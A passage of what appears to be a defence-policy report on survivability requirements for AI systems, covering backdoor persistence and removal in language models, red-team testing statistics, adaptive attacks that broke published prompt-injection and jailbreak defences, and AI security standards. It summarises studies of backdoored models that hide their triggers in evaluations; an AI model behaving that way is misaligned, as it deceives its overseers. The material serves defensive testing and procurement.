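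In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put up to eight backdoors into each of six language models and removed one at a time. Training a model to ignore one trigger often weakened other backdoors too. For example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of the other kinds.

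Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights. Planting the defender's own backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones, and unlearning the new backdoor then removed almost all the rest. In 35 of 40 follow-up runs, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. In models with two to four original backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36 percent of them. Sometimes the old trigger survived and set off the defender's planted action instead. The researchers could still find traces of the original trigger in a model's internal values even after it behaved normally again.

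These are better results than Pawelczyk and colleagues had, and the defender needs much less information. But the experimenters knew the original triggers and could check whether they still worked, which a team in the field can't do. The team can at most show that its method removed, say, 95 of 100 backdoors that testers planted in similar models, and an attacker may have used a kind the testers didn't think of. For a weapon, this kind of repair is best treated as a way to keep a doubtful model useful for a few weeks while the team trains another.

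### Do backdoors survive further training?

*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, made many people doubt that ordinary safety training could remove a backdoor. The researchers trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as writing insecure code when a trigger was present. These behaviours could persist through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (training on examples chosen to provoke the bad behaviour), according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations.

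Later results are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of a developer who unknowingly buys a backdoored model and turns it into a programming agent. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples greatly weakened the backdoor, but reinforcement learning afterwards changed little.

| Model | Attack success at delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
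|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

When the attacker had designed the backdoor to last, it still worked on the 7-billion-parameter model 76 percent of the time at the end. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so one-point differences are not meaningful.

Even 20 percent is too high for most missions. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Clean training also doesn't reliably help. A short control run by Bouger and colleagues, with no triggers in the data, left their backdoors intact. That run lasted 20 training steps, compared with 3,000 for Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning, which may explain much of the difference. A supplier's statement that it fine-tuned a model after buying it is therefore weak evidence that the model is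 clean.

### Patching a program and retraining a model

Once the system works again, CSA-10 requires its support team to keep up with the threat. Its patching requirements make sense for ordinary software, where a patch typically changes a few lines to close one flaw. Programmers can see what they changed and rerun the old tests to check that everything else still works (regression testing). Patches sometimes break things, but engineers have a fair idea of where to look.

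Retraining can change every weight in a model. If the vehicle finder learns to recognise striped trucks and its overall score rises from 94 to 95 percent, it may be correcting 30 old errors and making 20 new ones in every 1,000 photographs. The new errors might all be on photographs of trucks in snow, and no engineer can find the cause by reading the changed weights.

The sponsor can limit how much detection may worsen in each group of inputs that matters: "No retrained version shall enter service if, in any listed group, the share of vehicles it finds is more than two percentage points lower than that of the version it replaces." The groups have to include the old attacks, because retraining a detector to handle stripes may make it worse at handling roof patches.

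Retraining also brings in new data. When a new paint scheme appears, the team will want photographs of it quickly, and an adversary who expects this could get poisoned images into the training set. A tighter deadline leaves the team less time to check the photographs. A sponsor who gives the team 14 days to retrain should state that the new photographs go through the same checks as the original ones. For the first few hours, warning operators or switching to the fallback is safer than retraining.

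### Bills of materials for AI

The parts list in CSA-10 is a bill of materials for ordinary hardware and software, and other bodies have started to extend such lists to datasets and models. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum contents of such lists for AI systems. These requirements add to the general ones for software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. According to the newsletter CyberMaterial, the AI guidance calls for documenting models, datasets, providers and dependencies, among other things. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), so a sponsor who wants such a list has to require it in the contract.

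The most valuable entry for recovery is the model's ancestry. Suppose 40 programmes have fine-tuned the same public model, and a researcher finds a backdoor in it. Fine-tuning gave each programme's weights a different hash, so searching for the original hash among those weights finds none of them. If every programme's list names the parent model and its hash, a search of the lists finds all 40 in minutes. The sponsor should also ask for the hash of each signed dataset list and the date of each training run, because the team needs both to choose a checkpoint to restore.

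The main benefit of a bill of materials is that 40 programmes can start recovery on the same day, instead of each waiting for its own system to fail. It doesn't repair anything, and its accuracy depends on the supplier's honesty.

### Systems that keep learning in the field

If a system trains on what its sensors pick up, the enemy can poison it without getting near the developer's data. The system's known good condition also changes as it learns. After the first update, the weights no longer match the developer's signature, so the integrity check must either reject them or be turned off. If 100 drones each learn separately, the support team soon has 100 different models, none of which it has tested. If the drones share what they learn, poisoning one can corrupt the others.

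Moskalenko and colleagues explain that large models have difficulty adapting quickly without forgetting what they knew before. A sponsor needs to know both how well a model absorbs an attack and how fast it recovers, but these researchers complain that studies of resilience often measure only one.

The simplest requirement forbids learning in the field. The drones would record what they see, and the team would check the data, train a new version, test it and sign it at base. If the mission can't wait for that, the sponsor could allow updates under conditions: "The system shall log every input that changes its weights, shall keep its last signed weights on board, and shall return to them within one minute on command and at the end of each mission." Returning to the signed weights after each mission discards some of what the drone learned, but it limits the effect of any poisoned data to that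 mission. The team can then use the log at base to decide which changes to keep.

### When there is nothing to restore

Some compromises have no recovery in the sense of CSA-09. A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. An evasion attack doesn't change the model, so reloading the signed version achieves nothing, and the next truck with the same patch will also get through. A buyer may be unable to repair a model whose pre-training data was poisoned, having no clean checkpoint, no access to the data and no money for a new training run. A model may also be beyond repair if its developer kept no data records, since nobody can tell which version, if any, was clean.

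For these cases, the requirement should specify replacement instead of restoration. Joint Staff J6 allows for this by listing the ability to "replace or reconfigure capabilities" among the things a sponsor should define for CSA-09. The requirement might be worded as follows, with invented figures: "When the programme can no longer trust any version of the model, the system shall meet its fallback threshold within one hour and continue to meet it for 60 days. Within those 60 days, the programme shall field a replacement that shares no parent model and no unverified training data with the original."

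The last condition is expensive to meet, but it matters because a second model from another supplier may have trained on the same poisoned web page. For the vehicle finder, the team could train a spare on its own verified photographs and store it, and a tester could check that the spare works by making the unit switch to it during an exercise. A large language model may have no replacement whose training data anyone has verified. In that case, the sponsor has to decide before buying whether the mission could manage on the fallback permanently.

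## How can a tester show that the requirements are met?

A threshold binds a contractor only if some test result would count as failure. If the vehicle finder must find at least 70 percent of patched vehicles but finds 60 percent in the agreed test, the buyer can reject it.

The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which governs cyber testing during development, sets out the procedure for showing that requirements are met. A working group that includes testers helps draft the requirements and recommends changes to any that cannot be measured or tested. Government testers later check the delivered system against the requirements and recommend accepting or returning it. The contract must state what the contractor has to fix after a rejection. Testers may not drop a component from the test plan on the grounds that they know it will fail.

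### What the test manuals ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) covers survivability against all threats, from shells and jamming to cyberattacks. In cooperative tests, testers and the system's owner look for weaknesses under agreed conditions. In adversarial tests, a red team imitates the enemy while a trained unit uses the system on a mission. Testers report how well the unit prevented, mitigated and recovered from the attacks. They also report which alarms were false, which the standard wording of CSA-07 leaves out, and check whether each requirement is testable "with statistical confidence".

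A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing originally meant shooting real munitions at real equipment. For AI, it must now include poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation" (questioning a model to get information out of it). Testers get access to the training data and the trained model. They also keep a test set that shares no records with the training data and that the developers never see.

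The red team should have the system's weights, because it can't try the strongest attacks without them. A supplier may regard its weights as a trade secret, so the sponsor has to secure access to them in the contract. Developers should not have the test photographs, because they could train on them.

The AI manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the vehicle finder but not a language model that summarises reports. The summariser still falls under the general survivability manual, whose advice on AI is a few lines about poisoning and "other attacks". The 2026 cyber manual also lists model extraction but doesn't mention evasion, which is the main threat to a camera.

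All three manuals appear to be in force. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the two from 2024, without changes, in July 2026, and the cyber manual took effect in February. Guidebooks offer further advice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025, and a third version of the cyber guidebook followed in June, according to CSIAC (2025). The Navy's test organisation, OPTEVFOR, updated its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) that October. Programmes set the number of trials in their own test plans, so a sponsor needs to know what it can conclude from a given number of trials.

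### What 300 trials can show

Suppose a test team flies the vehicle finder over 300 trucks and it finds them all. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound $p_U$ is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

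If a finder misses no trucks in 300 trials, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent. A finder that misses 1 percent of trucks would still pass that test about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

The trials have to be separate events. If the 300 photographs come from only ten passes, and the finder either sees the truck throughout a pass or misses it throughout, the team has run ten trials and the bound is 26 percent.

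Most thresholds allow some failures, so the result of a test depends on the pass mark. For the requirement to find 70 percent of patched vehicles, a finder whose true rate is exactly 70 percent will find 78 or more in 100 passes just under 5 percent of the time. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence should therefore set the pass mark at 78, but a finder whose true rate is 80 percent would then fail about one test in four. With 400 passes, the pass mark drops to 74 percent, and the 80 percent finder almost always passes the test. A contractor with a good product should therefore want more trials, and the contract should state both the number of passes and the pass mark.

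These calculations hold only if the enemy's attacks come from the same distribution as the tester's. Suppose the enemy can choose among 1,000 paint schemes, and the finder misses every truck painted in any of five of them. If the tester picks a scheme at random for each of 300 passes, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the five comes up. The tester would then report that the miss rate against random paint is probably below 1 percent, which is true. An enemy who discovers one of the five will paint every truck that way, and the miss rate will be 100 percent. The test estimates an average, while the enemy looks for a maximum:

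$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\,[m(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a \in A}\, m(a)$$

Here $m(a)$ is the miss rate against attack $a$, $D$ is the distribution from which the tester draws attacks, and $A$ is the set of all attacks that the requirement allows.

The tester could instead treat each red team's whole campaign as one trial. If one team tries and fails, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that the next equally good team succeeds is 95 percent, which is almost uninformative. After ten failed campaigns the bound is 26 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent would take 59, which is more red teams than anyone will hire. A failed attack is therefore good evidence only if the team was skilled, well informed and given enough time.

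### Defences that passed their developers' tests

Past results give little reason to trust developers' own tests of their defences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. A year later, working with Athalye, they completely broke six of nine recent defences for image classifiers and partly broke a seventh. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences in 2020, although the developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

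In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in language models. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's restrictions. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
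| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters for inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The percentages come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They do show how misleading a fixed test can be, because two of the defences had let through as little as 1 percent of a standard set of attacks. Inside knowledge also helped attackers against one of the hidden checks, where attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without it and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the defence.

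More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. On a selected subset of the tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time. Automated attackers have probably improved since then, but a sponsor who accepts only automated tests is still taking a risk. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the models often used to grade such tests can be fooled. They conclude that a test can show only that determined attempts to break a defence failed, which does not prove the defence robust.

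*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared defences on two models, first against a fixed set of attacks and then against an attacker who had ten attempts. The extra attempts raised attack success by 8 to 40 percentage points. On one model, a buyer relying on the fixed set would have picked the weaker of two defences. A combination of defences did best, but an adaptive attacker still beat it on up to 45 percent of the harmful behaviours tested. The combination also increased wrongful refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

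According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), claims about language-model safety now need adaptive testing to be credible. It cites an earlier team that completely broke one of 12 defences by making three changes to an attack the defence's developers had used. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every reported figure comes from an attacker who knows the defence, and the researchers identify the one defence they couldn't test this way within their budget. A sponsor could likewise treat a defence as untested if it has faced only a fixed set of attacks.

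### Tested thresholds or a safer architecture?

If no test can prove robustness, a sponsor could instead require an architecture in which a fooled model can't do much harm. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes such a design, with a proven boundary on the actions that a language model's inputs can authorise. Adaptive attackers failed to authorise an action in all 12 attempts, even when they simulated an insider with full information. Those failures alone would leave an upper bound of 22 percent on the attackers' success rate, but the proof and an exhaustive check of the possible cases make the result convincing. No such proof covers the protection of the model's answers, which stopped 94 percent of a fixed set of attacks.

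The strongest objection to this approach is that it doesn't help when the mission depends on the model being right. A sponsor who required only a safe architecture could end up with a drone that harms nobody but can't find what it is looking for. Requiring a particular architecture also ties developers to one means of protection, which the Joint Staff's approach is meant to avoid.

Defenders of tested thresholds can point out that buyers accept armour based on live-fire tests, without any proof. A sponsor could likewise specify the attacker's resources, have an independent red team attack the system with them, and repeat the test with other teams. Suppose five specialists with access to the weights fail to defeat a vehicle detector in three months, and the same team defeats a rival product in an afternoon. The buyer then has a good reason to prefer the first product, although neither result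 gives a probability of survival in war. One working attack is also enough to show that a system fails the requirement.

The comparison with live fire has a serious weakness, though. An enemy has to pay for every shell, but once a laboratory finds a paint scheme that works, every unit can copy it. The cost of finding the attack is therefore a poor guide to the cost of using it. A state that fears the drone might spend a hundred times the tester's budget. Better AI tools will also let the same five specialists try more attacks in three months, so a pass from 2026 may be much weaker evidence in 2028 that the system is survivable.

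A determined enemy may eventually beat a tested threshold, so the sponsor should not treat a pass as a lasting guarantee, though tests can still be used to reject weak systems. The sponsor should require an architecture that limits what the system can do, tested thresholds for what it has to perceive or judge, and a fallback in case an enemy beats those thresholds.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines the evidence a sponsor has by this stage, including signature checks, red-team reports, proofs and a supplier's records. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The paper's top claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers can divide this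 claim into smaller ones until somebody can check the evidence for each.

| Claim about the vehicle finder | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training used only signed records | The program caught all 1,500 planted changes | Someone poisoned a record before signing |
| The drone loads only approved weights | It loaded none of 1,000 altered copies | The approved weights contain a backdoor |
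| It finds 70 percent of patched vehicles | A red team with the weights failed to push it lower in three months | A better team, or a new kind of attack |
| The mission continues without the finder | A unit met the fallback threshold in an exercise | The unit has to rely on the fallback for weeks |

The last column is the most useful for a commander because it shows that the first two claims have firm evidence within their limits, while the third depends on how good the red team was.

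An assurance case also makes gaps between test teams easier to spot. Kapusta and colleagues describe a penetration-testing team that looks only for ordinary software flaws, and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Each finds its own area acceptable, and neither checks whether a printed patch could make the robot move dangerously. If the assurance case includes a claim about hostile sensor inputs, someone has to supply evidence for it. Teams can combine their evidence more easily if they assume the same enemy. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report, recommends giving testers and contractors common simulation tools, which may include shared threat models.

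The case may be biased, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case, a similar kind of document, was full of errors, and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute each claim, and the case should state in advance which test result would disprove that claim.

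### When an update needs a new test

A test result applies only to the version tested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks fell from 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.72 percent for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 percent for the point release that followed. For the kind of attack that needs the fewest resources, the rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent. A buyer who relied on the Fable 5 result would have underestimated the risk from a supposedly minor update.

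Fable 5 did better partly because it refused to engage more often. Refusing may be fine for a public chatbot, but a report summariser that refuses to read a suspicious report has failed its mission. A tester should therefore count refusals as failures whenever the mission needs an answer.

The Department of Defense's AI manual requires programme managers to decide in advance which events will trigger new tests. The Department of War's cyber manual lists changes that call for reassessment, such as software releases, new components and new attack techniques. Retraining isn't on the list by name, but a sponsor should treat new weights as a software release. For the vehicle finder, the triggers might be:

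| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a version rounded to fit a smaller chip | All stored attacks, for every group of vehicles that matters |
| New camera or image processing | Printed patches on real trucks |
| New alarm setting or switching rule | False alarms and handover to the fallback |
| New parent model or training method | Full red-team test |
| New enemy technique, or a published attack on a similar model | Full red-team test of the version in service |

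A full red-team test takes five specialists three months, or 15 person-months of work, so testing every version this way would be impractical. If the team retrains the finder every week, it would take 780 person-months a year, or 65 people working full time. Testers will therefore run only the stored attacks against most weekly versions. These can show that a version has got worse, but not that it would withstand a new attack. The sponsor can limit the risk by requiring a full red-team test at set intervals, such as every six months.

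The two-point limit on what a retrained version may lose also needs a fixed reference point. If each version is compared only with the one it replaces, 26 weekly updates can add up to a loss of 52 points. The sponsor should therefore write, "Against every stored attack, the share of vehicles found shall be no more than two percentage points below that of the last version to pass a full red-team test."

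## What do existing AI security standards and laws require?

A sponsor writing survivability requirements for a learned system can borrow from several AI security standards and laws. Some require the developer to apply a control, such as encrypting the vehicle finder's weights. Others require a process, such as reviewing the risk of poisoning every year. A few require an outcome, which a tester can check only if the requirement sets a threshold, such as finding 70 percent of patched vehicles.

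### Existing controls with notes for AI

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use. The Pentagon also selects controls from it when it authorises a system. NIST is now writing overlays for AI, which select and adapt the relevant controls. The most detailed text so far is an outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. It covers predictive AI, which includes image classifiers such as the vehicle finder. Its two examples are a system that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants.

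The outline assumes that an organisation already applies the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, the set of controls NIST intends for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. A system that finds targets in wartime would probably rate higher, so a military sponsor would have to start from a stricter baseline.

For each of 11 sample controls, NIST can reword the control, fill in a blank that the catalogue leaves to the organisation, or add to the explanatory discussion. It adds discussion to all 11, fills in a blank in one and rewords none. The blank is for how often to scan for flaws. NIST specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals", so the organisation still decides part of the schedule. The added discussion is helpful but not binding, so an assessor would have trouble failing a system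 for ignoring it.

The vehicle finder's developer would still have substantial work to do. NIST's control on least privilege suggests giving every training pipeline and every running service its own identity, with access only to the datasets and model files it needs. The program on the drone would then be unable to read the training photographs. Another control calls for protection against the theft of information about the model, since a thief could use it to prepare better attacks. A third covers monitoring, with automated tools that identify poisoning and evasion attempts. The outline sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms, so a developer could install the three runway monitors that together rejected 39 percent of correct answers and claim compliance.

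The sample control closest to a survivability requirement concerns quality metrics, which can include benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that misses the organisation's own metrics. If a sponsor writes "finds 70 percent of patched vehicles" into the control, the control becomes a threshold requirement. If the organisation lets its developer choose the metric, the developer may choose accuracy on ordinary photographs.

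NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may add, including provenance, system partitioning and fail-safe procedures. None comes from the catalogue's contingency planning family, which covers backup and recovery. The moderate baseline already includes those controls, so NIST presumably expects them to work for AI without changes. One of them, CP-10, requires recovery to "a known state" within a time the organisation chooses. Restoring a model from a backup that contains a backdoor also returns it to a known state, but the backdoor remains.

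NIST planned to publish the first two volumes of the series as drafts by June 2026 and to finish all five in 2027. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the latest draft. (The new name follows an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". A program that sorts job applications now counts as predictive super intelligence.)

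### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other project applies to an organisation as a whole. Its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes such as "Incidents are contained", and the Cyber AI Profile adds advice on what each outcome means for AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), gives separate advice on securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

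The word "outcome" is a little misleading here. "Incidents are contained" describes a result without specifying an attacker, metric or threshold, so two assessors could disagree about whether an organisation has achieved it.

For many outcomes, including four of the six on carrying out a recovery, the advice on securing AI systems is just "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." For the other two, Megas and colleagues explain that recovery may be as simple as restoring data from a backup, may require returning to an older version of the software, and in the most complicated cases may mean retraining the model completely. They add that if the data caused the incident, the organisation may have to change or add to it. They don't suggest how long any of this should take.

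The draft is stronger on investigation. Megas and colleagues give top priority to recording when a model was trained, with which settings and on which version of the dataset. The vehicle finder's team would need this record to work out which checkpoint predates a poisoning.

NIST planned to release a fuller public draft of the profile in 2026 and held three working sessions on it in April and May. The project's page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

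### A European standard that began as a British code

The British government instead wrote a separate list of requirements for AI. Its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, turned the code into a technical specification and then into a full European standard. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the 13 principles and most of the wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

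Anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet each provision that uses the word "shall". The provisions with "should" are recommendations.

| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document where the data came from and how the model uses it | Record the address of each page and the time of download |
| Weights | Protect them in proportion if they could be confidential; publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Check that outputs don't let users reconstruct non-public parts of the model |
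| Hostile inputs | Design the system to withstand attacks | Watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour |
| Testing | Carry out a security assessment before release | Use independent testers; repeat the tests after a major update |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |

In the last row, an operator must have a recovery plan and test it, but ETSI only recommends that the operator be able to restore a known good state. Leaving this optional would be strange for ordinary software but may be realistic for a learned system, because there may be no good state to restore. In that case, ETSI could have required a replacement.

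ETSI's requirement on hostile inputs is ambitious. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Whether a vehicle finder that misses 30 percent of trucks carrying adversarial patches complies depends on what "withstand" means. If the word is taken literally, no image recogniser could comply, since a tarpaulin over the truck would defeat it. In practice an assessor would probably accept evidence that the developer considered attacks and did something about them, so the requirement would test the developer's process rather than the system's performance.

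The standard states that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after their owners have applied controls. A sponsor should account for this remaining risk when deciding how much to depend on the system.

Some of the organisations that matter most to a buyer may also fall outside these rules. The British code probably doesn't apply to companies that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them. A public model library that only hosts other people's files could therefore distribute an altered copy of a popular model without breaking the code. The buyer would have to detect the alteration, and the provision on publishing hashes helps only if the original developer follows it.

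In January 2026, ETSI was still developing a companion document to help assessors decide whether a company complies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their life. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring, policing and essential infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. A company that fails to meet its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

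Where appropriate, developers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These actions overlap almost entirely with the Joint Staff's four pillars. They go further than the NIST outline, because a company that only prevents attacks and has no plan for resolving them would struggle to argue that it complies.

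But the article qualifies every important requirement with the word "appropriate", and it doesn't specify how well a system must resist an attack or how fast it must recover. It requires companies to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a company could declare that its vehicle finder detects 94 percent of vehicles without mentioning that it finds only 20 percent of patched ones. The article allows backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness but doesn't require them.

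The Act wouldn't apply to the vehicle finder, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A military sponsor can still borrow its wording, and the sponsor's suppliers may already follow the Act's requirements for their civilian products.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most systems already on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have until August 2030.

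The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component, which depends on the purpose the provider intends. For example, a camera system that recognises cars at a junction is probably not a safety component if its provider intends it only to make traffic flow more efficiently, even though an attacker may be able to cause a crash by fooling it. A military sponsor scoring a system's risk category would have to consider what happens when an attacker alters its output, which is a better basis for setting survivability requirements.

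The delay happened partly because the harmonised technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate", so much of the word's practical meaning will come from the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standard. They released the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), for comment in May, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. StandICT.eu's summary of the draft's scope, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems (prEN 18282)*, repeats the verbs and attacks listed in Article 15 of the EU AI Act and promises "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. If those criteria include measured limits, they could become the first AI security thresholds with legal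 weight in Europe. If they only require a company to document its choices, Article 15 will in practice require only a process.

To speed up delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) exceptionally allowed them to skip the final vote if the comment round goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. A weak criterion may therefore be published even if an expert spots it. Their quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to be adopted, in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*).

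After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews whether it matches the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies get the presumption of conformity only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. If the cybersecurity standard comes out on schedule, less than eleven months will remain for that review and for companies to change their products before the first deadline.

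### Guidance on data, and what defence adds

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. Unlike the other proposals, it concentrates on data. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, encrypting it in storage, checking it with hashes and digitally signing each trusted revision. They also suggest that buyers ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised. A supplier can honestly sign such a certificate for a poisoned dataset if nobody has discovered the poisoning. The certificate is still useful because it obliges the supplier to check published reports of poisoning.

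The guidance is voluntary, but it is the easiest of these documents to turn into a requirement, because a tester can count the altered records that the hashes and signatures fail to detect.

Defence has no finished equivalent of the European standard. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write one. The act calls for a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. It also calls for a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the department buys, including its weights and training data. Congress wanted this framework to build on the security rules that already apply to defence contractors.

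The act specifies which threats the Pentagon must cover and lets the Pentagon decide how well a system has to withstand them. That is sensible, since Congress can't know what share of patched trucks a drone needs to find. But if the Pentagon passes that decision on to programmes, and the programmes pass it on to contractors, nobody will have set a threshold. The Marine Corps guidebook has the same weakness, although it does specify which figures programme managers have to supply.

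Two other American documents help engineers apply the existing process. The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to adapt the department's ordinary cyber risk process to an AI system. MITRE's SAFE-AI (2025) matches known attacks on AI to controls in NIST's catalogue, with separate coverage of the model, its data, the platform it runs on and the surrounding environment. A team assessing the vehicle finder could use SAFE-AI to notice that its controls protect the weights on the server but not the copy on the drone. The team would still need a red team to find out what a printed patch does.

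The British Ministry of Defence's directive on "dependable" AI, *JSP 936* (2024), covers a system's whole life. It relies mainly on governance and assurance, which means that teams have to plan, assign responsibility and collect evidence that the system is good enough. This could work well with the kind of assurance case described earlier, because the team would have to produce evidence for its claims about attacks. The thresholds would have to come from each system's own requirements.

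### What the comparison shows

| Proposal | Form | Covers | Prevention | Mitigation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's sample overlay | Controls | Data, weights, inputs | Limited access, scanning, threat analysis | Monitoring and alerts | Left to the existing baseline |
| NIST's draft profile | Outcomes without thresholds | Data, weights, inputs | Additions to an existing security programme | Mostly the usual methods of containment | Backup, rollback or full retraining |
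| ETSI standard and UK code | Mostly processes | Data, weights, inputs | Access control, documentation, hashes | Logs and monitoring | A tested plan; a known good state is optional |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Outcome without a threshold | Data, weights, inputs | "Appropriate" measures | Detection and response; backup plans allowed | Measures to "resolve" attacks |
| Joint data guidance | Recommended controls | Data | Provenance, hashes, signatures, encryption | Checks on data quality | Not its main subject |
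| US defence act for 2026 | An order to write a policy and a framework | Data, weights, inputs | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |

All but one of these proposals cover data, weights and inputs, so a sponsor who follows any of those will at least consider all three routes of attack. The columns on the right show weaker coverage. Mitigation mostly means detecting an attack and reporting it. Few provisions address the CSA-08 requirement to keep enough function to finish the mission. The exceptions are the backup plans in Article 15 and the fail-safe procedures on NIST's list of possible additions.

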